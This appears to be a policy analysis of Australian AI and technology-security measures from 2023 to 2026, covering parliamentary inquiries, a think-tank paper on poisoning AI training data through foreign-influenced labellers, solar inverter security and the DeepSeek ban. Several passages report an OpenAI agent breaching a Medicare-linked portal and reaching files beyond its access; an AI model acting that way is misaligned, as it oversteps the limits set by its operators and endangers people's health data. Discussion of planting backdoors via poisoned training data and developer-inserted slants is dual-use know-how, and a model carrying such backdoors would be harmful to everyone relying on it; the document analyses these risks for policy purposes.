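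The Australian Government (2026) tabled its response to the Senate inquiry on 1 April 2026, about sixteen months after the final report. By August its position had begun to shift. *From patchwork to playbook* (Webb, Newcomb and colleagues, 2026) describes plans for an Office of AI in the prime minister's department, mandatory Australian standards for AI, and legislation in early 2027. It also reports that the government had ruled out a single regulatory framework for the whole economy. The prime minister had not said who would have to follow the standards.

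On 20 August 2026, both houses of Parliament set up a joint committee on AI with support from the government and the opposition. Its subjects included national security, the adequacy of existing law, and copyright. In June, an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks on its own) from OpenAI had breached a web portal linked to Australia's healthcare system. The breach became public only in September, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026).

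The committee wrote to the prime minister on 12 October with early advice. It recommended placing independent experts inside leading AI companies to report on safety and incidents. It also wanted security agencies to see new models early, as a condition of companies training them in Australia, and called for an immediate review of how the government protected its own data. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised to the inquiry and said the company would support mandatory reporting of such incidents, according to Xinhua.

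In November the government proposed an AI safety regulator, which iTnews' *Gov proposes AI safety regulator* links to the same incident. A separate rapid review made 18 recommendations. According to EconoTimes' *Australia Advances Planned AI Safety Regulator After Medicare Access Incident* (2026), these included a duty to report misaligned AI behaviour (behaviour that conflicts with what people intended) and possible changes to criminal law for companies that fail to prevent harm.

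The joint committee's final report followed later that month with more than 40 recommendations, none of which is law yet. Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI* says they include the regulator and a permanent parliamentary committee to oversee AI. Telecompaper's *Australian AI committee backs data centre investment and local compute* reports that the committee also supported training advanced models in Australia, subject to conditions on the companies.

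Other inquiries have dealt with the infrastructure behind AI. The Senate began one in May 2026, and Parliament of Australia's *Artificial intelligence and data centres* (2026) gave 16 November as the inquiry's reporting date. The prime minister's department ran its own consultation, and ATSE responded in October with advice on regulating data centres and the development of the most advanced models.

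Some of these proposals resemble what the Centre asked for, especially independent scrutiny of developers. But the accounts of the 2026 reforms do not mention the Centre and give a different reason for the change. In the healthcare incident, an AI system got into files it should not have reached, and there is no suggestion that anyone had tampered with its training data.

Concern about copyright may do more to advance the Centre's first recommendation than concern about security has. The joint committee wants AI companies that train on Australian creators' work to pay those creators, with penalties for companies that don't comply. Webb and colleagues had expected the committee to consider whether developers should also have to be more open about their training material. Payment would be hard to enforce without some record of what a company had used. That record could also help someone investigate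 poisoning, but only if it showed which version of each work the company had collected.

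## Foreign states, foreign technology and AI-enabled attacks

"Poison the Well" devotes one page to foreign interference, meaning covert, deceptive or coercive activity for a foreign state. Falk and Brown began by noting that Mike Burgess, the head of Australia's domestic security service, had recently described interference as the service's most pressing concern. They then extended their argument about data labellers, suggesting that a hostile state could corrupt a Western AI model by proxy, in a third country where people label the data.

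### Interference by proxy

Falk and Brown noted that China and Russia had significant interests in Africa and South America. They also pointed to endemic corruption in the public services of Kenya, Uganda, the Philippines and Venezuela, where AI companies buy labelling work. A state could therefore get bias and misinformation into the training data by putting pressure on corrupt officials, without approaching the labellers.

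The premises are reasonably well documented but very general. The evidence of foreign presence consists of articles on Russian arms sales in sub-Saharan Africa, China's economic relations with Venezuela, and the effects of the Ukraine war on Kenya. The paper does not connect Russia or China to any labelling company. The Philippines is outside both regions the paper names. Falk and Brown called their idea a "hypothesis" and admitted that they had no evidence of such attacks.

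Labelling work usually passes between a foreign AI company and a private contractor, so a corrupt official would not normally handle the data. The official might threaten the contractor's licence or make it hire certain people, but the paper does not explain how this pressure would lead to false labels. An intelligence agency could more simply put enough poisoned documents on the open web to create a backdoor, without involving anyone in Nairobi or Manila. Working through a proxy makes more sense for the later stages of training, when developers use smaller sets of examples that outsiders cannot easily reach.

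A government with authority over an AI developer would have an even more direct route. "Poison the Well" does not discuss models built in China, but three months earlier the Centre published a paper about Chinese manufacturers of another product.

### Solar inverters and remote control

A solar inverter converts the current from solar panels into the form that homes and the electricity grid use. In *Power Out?*, Falk and Brown (2023) argued that these devices had become a security risk to the grid. The paper shows in more detail how the Centre reasoned about foreign technology, although it is not about AI.

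Australia had more than three million rooftop solar systems by January 2022. Falk and Brown put China's share of the world inverter market at about 76%. They quoted James Paterson, the opposition's spokesman on cyber security, as saying that Chinese companies supplied almost 60% of Australia's smart inverters.

Most new inverters, unlike older ones, connect to the internet so that owners and manufacturers can monitor and control them. The same connection can give an attacker a way in. Researchers at the University of New South Wales, with funding from the Centre, demonstrated this in two simulations. In one, they intercepted a command sent to an inverter and replayed it later to switch the inverter off. In the other, they attacked the web service behind an inverter and locked the owner out.

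Helge Janicke, the Centre's research director, warned that an attack on many solar inverters at once could destabilise the whole grid and cause widespread blackouts, though losing one household's solar power would not disrupt it. In the worst case, operators would face a "black start", in which power stations cannot restart without an outside source of electricity, and recovery could take a week.

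Falk and Brown exaggerated when they wrote that such scenarios "have occurred", because their example falls well short of a blackout. In 2022 a Dutch hacker known as Jelle Ursem got into a monitoring system from the Chinese manufacturer Solarman. Ursem could see customers' personal data, delete their accounts, and alter and upload firmware, the software built into an inverter. The case is still worrying because someone with that access could plausibly have prepared a larger attack.

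The argument about China rests on Article 7 of its National Intelligence Law, which requires organisations and citizens to support state intelligence work and keep it secret. Falk and Brown called the wording ambiguous at best, and at worst a demand for interference or surveillance. Falk told *The Australian* that the problem was comparable to the one that led Australia to ban "high risk vendors" from its 5G network in 2018 (Ison, 2023, *Research says solar panels a cyber risk*). Falk and Brown's paper also quotes Burgess on that ban, from his earlier job as head of the Australian Signals Directorate, so both papers rely on his view of the threat.

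This argument is much better than the one about labellers. The manufacturer sells the device, often keeps a connection to it, and answers to the government that might want to misuse it. But the argument lacks evidence that Beijing has ever ordered such misuse or intends to. The labelling argument lacks that evidence too, along with most of the links between the government and the technology.

Inspections have not confirmed claims of hidden equipment in Chinese solar inverters. In May 2025 Reuters reported that American officials had found unexplained communication devices inside some Chinese inverters, and PV Tech repeated the story in *‘Rogue’ devices found in Chinese solar inverters raises cybersecurity alarm in Europe* (2025). The number of devices was never made public, according to pv magazine's *U.S. authorities find no definitive evidence of hidden devices* (2026). The US Department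 of Energy then inspected about 30 inverters. Groom reported for Reuters in February 2026 that two differed from their documentation, but the department judged the differences unintentional and harmless. It found "no definitive evidence" of malicious wireless equipment.

That is reassuring about hidden hardware, though 30 is a small sample. Falk and Brown's argument does not depend on hidden hardware, so the result does not rebut it. The department itself said that any device able to communicate carries some risk of remote access.

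### What the inverter paper changed

The Centre wanted the government to assess the security of every inverter on sale, whatever its origin, and make manufacturers fix any weaknesses. Inverters and other connected devices that mattered to critical infrastructure would need a security rating. Seriously flawed inverters would come off the market, and their makers would have to recall or repair those already in use. Falk and Brown also suggested that the government consider banning devices from high-risk vendors, but only in critical infrastructure and important government sites.

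The main remedies do not address the main fear, which is that a manufacturer will switch devices off on its government's orders. Testing can find a weak password or an unencrypted connection, but it cannot show how a manufacturer will respond to such an order. An inverter could pass every test and still be shut down remotely by its maker. Only a vendor ban, or a technical limit on what the maker can do remotely, addresses that risk.

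On its website, CSCRC says the paper came up in parliamentary budget hearings and "sparked a series of initiatives across Australia". Martin Squire, an energy department official, did describe the paper's findings to a Senate committee in October 2023. But iTnews' *Solar inverter cyber security standards coming* also reports that the department had received money for inverter security in October 2022, ten months before the paper came out. The paper seems to have drawn attention to work that was already under way.

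The Centre may have had more influence through less visible work. It led an industry working group on the security of small energy devices, sat on a national reference group for them, and contributed to work at Standards Australia, the country's main standards body. Jemena, an energy company and a member of the Centre, was evaluating a risk assessment tool from the same research.

By early 2024 the government was planning standards for inverters, batteries and car chargers. Dudley-Nicholson reported in *Australia will issue rules for 'risky' solar inverters* that Home Affairs also wanted a framework for technology risks across the economy. Standards Australia published a roadmap, and InnovationAus reported that the experts behind it thought Australia might have to write its own standards for home energy equipment.

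The first binding rules were much more basic. They apply to consumer devices made from 4 March 2026, including "consumer energy resources", televisions, watches and baby monitors. The Department of Home Affairs' *Security standards for smart devices* sets out three duties. Passwords must be unique to each device or chosen by the user, and manufacturers must provide a way to report security problems and publish how long they will supply security updates.

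Home energy equipment was added late. The original study of the policy's costs and benefits had left it out, so the energy department wrote a supplement, according to the Minister for Home Affairs' *Explanatory Statement, Cyber Security (Security Standards for Smart Devices) Rules 2025* (2025). The rules still exclude smart meters because electricity retailers, not households, normally buy them.

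The department can order a recall, which is close to what the Centre recommended. It can also have experts examine a product, but manufacturers otherwise declare their own compliance, and no test or rating is required before sale. The millions of inverters already on Australian roofs are exempt. None of the three duties limits a manufacturer's remote control. The duty on updates requires manufacturers to keep supplying updates for the period they have promised. This is a sensible defence against ordinary hackers, but it preserves the connection that worried Falk and Brown.

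In June 2026 the government used the Department of Home Affairs' *Horizon 2 Action Plan* (2026) to promise a national approach to security for home energy equipment. It also promised to use a framework for assessing technology vendors to inform regulation. The specific rules for inverters were still only planned at that point, nearly three years after "Power Out?".

### DeepSeek and the country of origin

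Australia has also restricted foreign software. On 4 April 2023 the government banned the Chinese-owned video app TikTok from devices belonging to federal departments and agencies, as University of Queensland's *Is the clock ticking on TikTok?* recounts. On 4 February 2025 it did the same to DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose chatbot had become popular worldwide a few weeks earlier. The Centre had just stopped work, so the DeepSeek ban is a useful test of the Centre's reasoning but doesn't show how much influence the Centre had.

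The secretary of Home Affairs ordered agencies to remove DeepSeek's products, apps and web services from government systems and devices. The stated reason was an unacceptable security risk, particularly from the amount of data DeepSeek collected and the possibility that a foreign government could demand it in ways that conflict with Australian law. The minister, Tony Burke, said the approach did not single out any country. Private citizens could still use the chatbot.

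The reasoning about the app is close to that of "Power Out?", since there is again a live connection and a legal power to exploit it. If a public servant pastes a draft briefing into the chatbot, the text goes to a company that Chinese law can compel to cooperate with intelligence agencies, and the user cannot see what happens to it after that.

DeepSeek also publishes its models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone with suitable computers can download them and run the model without using DeepSeek's servers. If those computers have no outside connection, the briefing stays on them and DeepSeek cannot change the model afterwards. The ban's wording seems broad enough to cover a copy run this way, but the concern about data collection does not apply to it.

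The remaining risk is to integrity. A developer could train a political slant or a backdoor into a model before releasing it, and everyone who used the model would be exposed. "Poison the Well" describes essentially the same danger, except that here the attacker is the developer. But a model's country of origin does not show who has tampered with it. The reported backdoor in DeepSeek R1 came from an outsider, and an American company that trained on the same public code might have ended up with it too.

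Some critics thought bans on single products missed the larger problem. UNSW's *Australia needs a robust cybersecurity overhaul* (2023) accepted that the TikTok ban removed one risk but called the method "whack-a-mole". Foreign interference also targets universities, businesses and the media, which a ban covering only government devices does not protect. A supplier from a friendly country is not necessarily safe either. The law firm Hamilton Locke's *Securing the smart grid* points out that hackers can break into a trusted vendor and put malicious code in its updates.

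Erika Langerova, an energy researcher in Prague, makes a serious case for the other side, defending the European Union's decision to stop funding energy projects that use Chinese inverters. Giving high-risk vendors access to grid controls was "an avoidable vulnerability", Langerova said in PV Tech's *EU bans funding for energy projects using Chinese inverters*. Even a careful buyer who fixes bad passwords cannot change the laws that a supplier has to obey.

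The United States went further in July 2026 and barred new inverter models made abroad unless they receive an exemption. PV Tech's *US government bans foreign-produced inverters* notes that the rule applies regardless of the maker's nationality. This avoids singling out China, but it treats a German factory like a Chinese one, although the two face different laws. It is also expensive, because American factories cannot yet meet domestic demand. Such a rule would be even more difficult for Australia, which imports most of its technology.

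Country of origin matters most when a supplier keeps a live connection to its product and the supplier's government can secretly compel it to use that connection. This is the case for the DeepSeek app and many inverters. Country of origin matters less for a model on an isolated computer, where thorough testing for the model's intended job is more important.

### The threats of 2026

The 2026 plan says that foreign states are targeting Australian government systems and critical infrastructure for espionage, disruption and destruction, and may already have positioned themselves for future attacks. This supports the general warning in "Power Out?", but it is not evidence of an attack through inverters. The plan comes from a department that was a member of the Centre, and it relies on the Australian Signals Directorate, another member.

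The plan's two figures on AI, both from the technology company IBM, concern different threats from the one in "Poison the Well". Attackers used AI in 16% of data breaches in 2024, and 97% of organisations that reported an AI-related security incident lacked proper controls on access to their AI systems. Neither figure measures how often anyone poisons training data. A successful backdoor might also go unnoticed, so the absence of backdoors from such statistics is only weak evidence that they are rare.

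When the government launched the plan, Burke warned that AI can mimic voices and that employees can be tricked into uploading malicious software, according to the Department of Home Affairs' *Securing our future* (2026). In 2023, Falk and Brown's "Poison the Well" mentioned such threats only as subjects that others had already covered. That was a fair choice for a short paper on a neglected problem, but it means the paper offers little help with the kinds of AI-enabled crime that the government now talks about most.

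"Poison the Well" is even less helpful on the OpenAI agent's breach of the portal linked to Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, because it did not discuss AI systems that themselves break into computers. The omission is understandable, since agents were still rudimentary in November 2023.

The breach also shows a limit of any policy based mainly on country of origin. OpenAI is American, so a list of vendors exposed to Chinese law would not have included it. Limits on what an agent can reach, and quick reporting when it goes beyond them, would have been more useful. In its June plan, published before the breach became public, the government moved some way towards such reporting. It promised to gather more information about AI incidents in critical infrastructure and to check whether existing crisis arrangements could cope with a major one.
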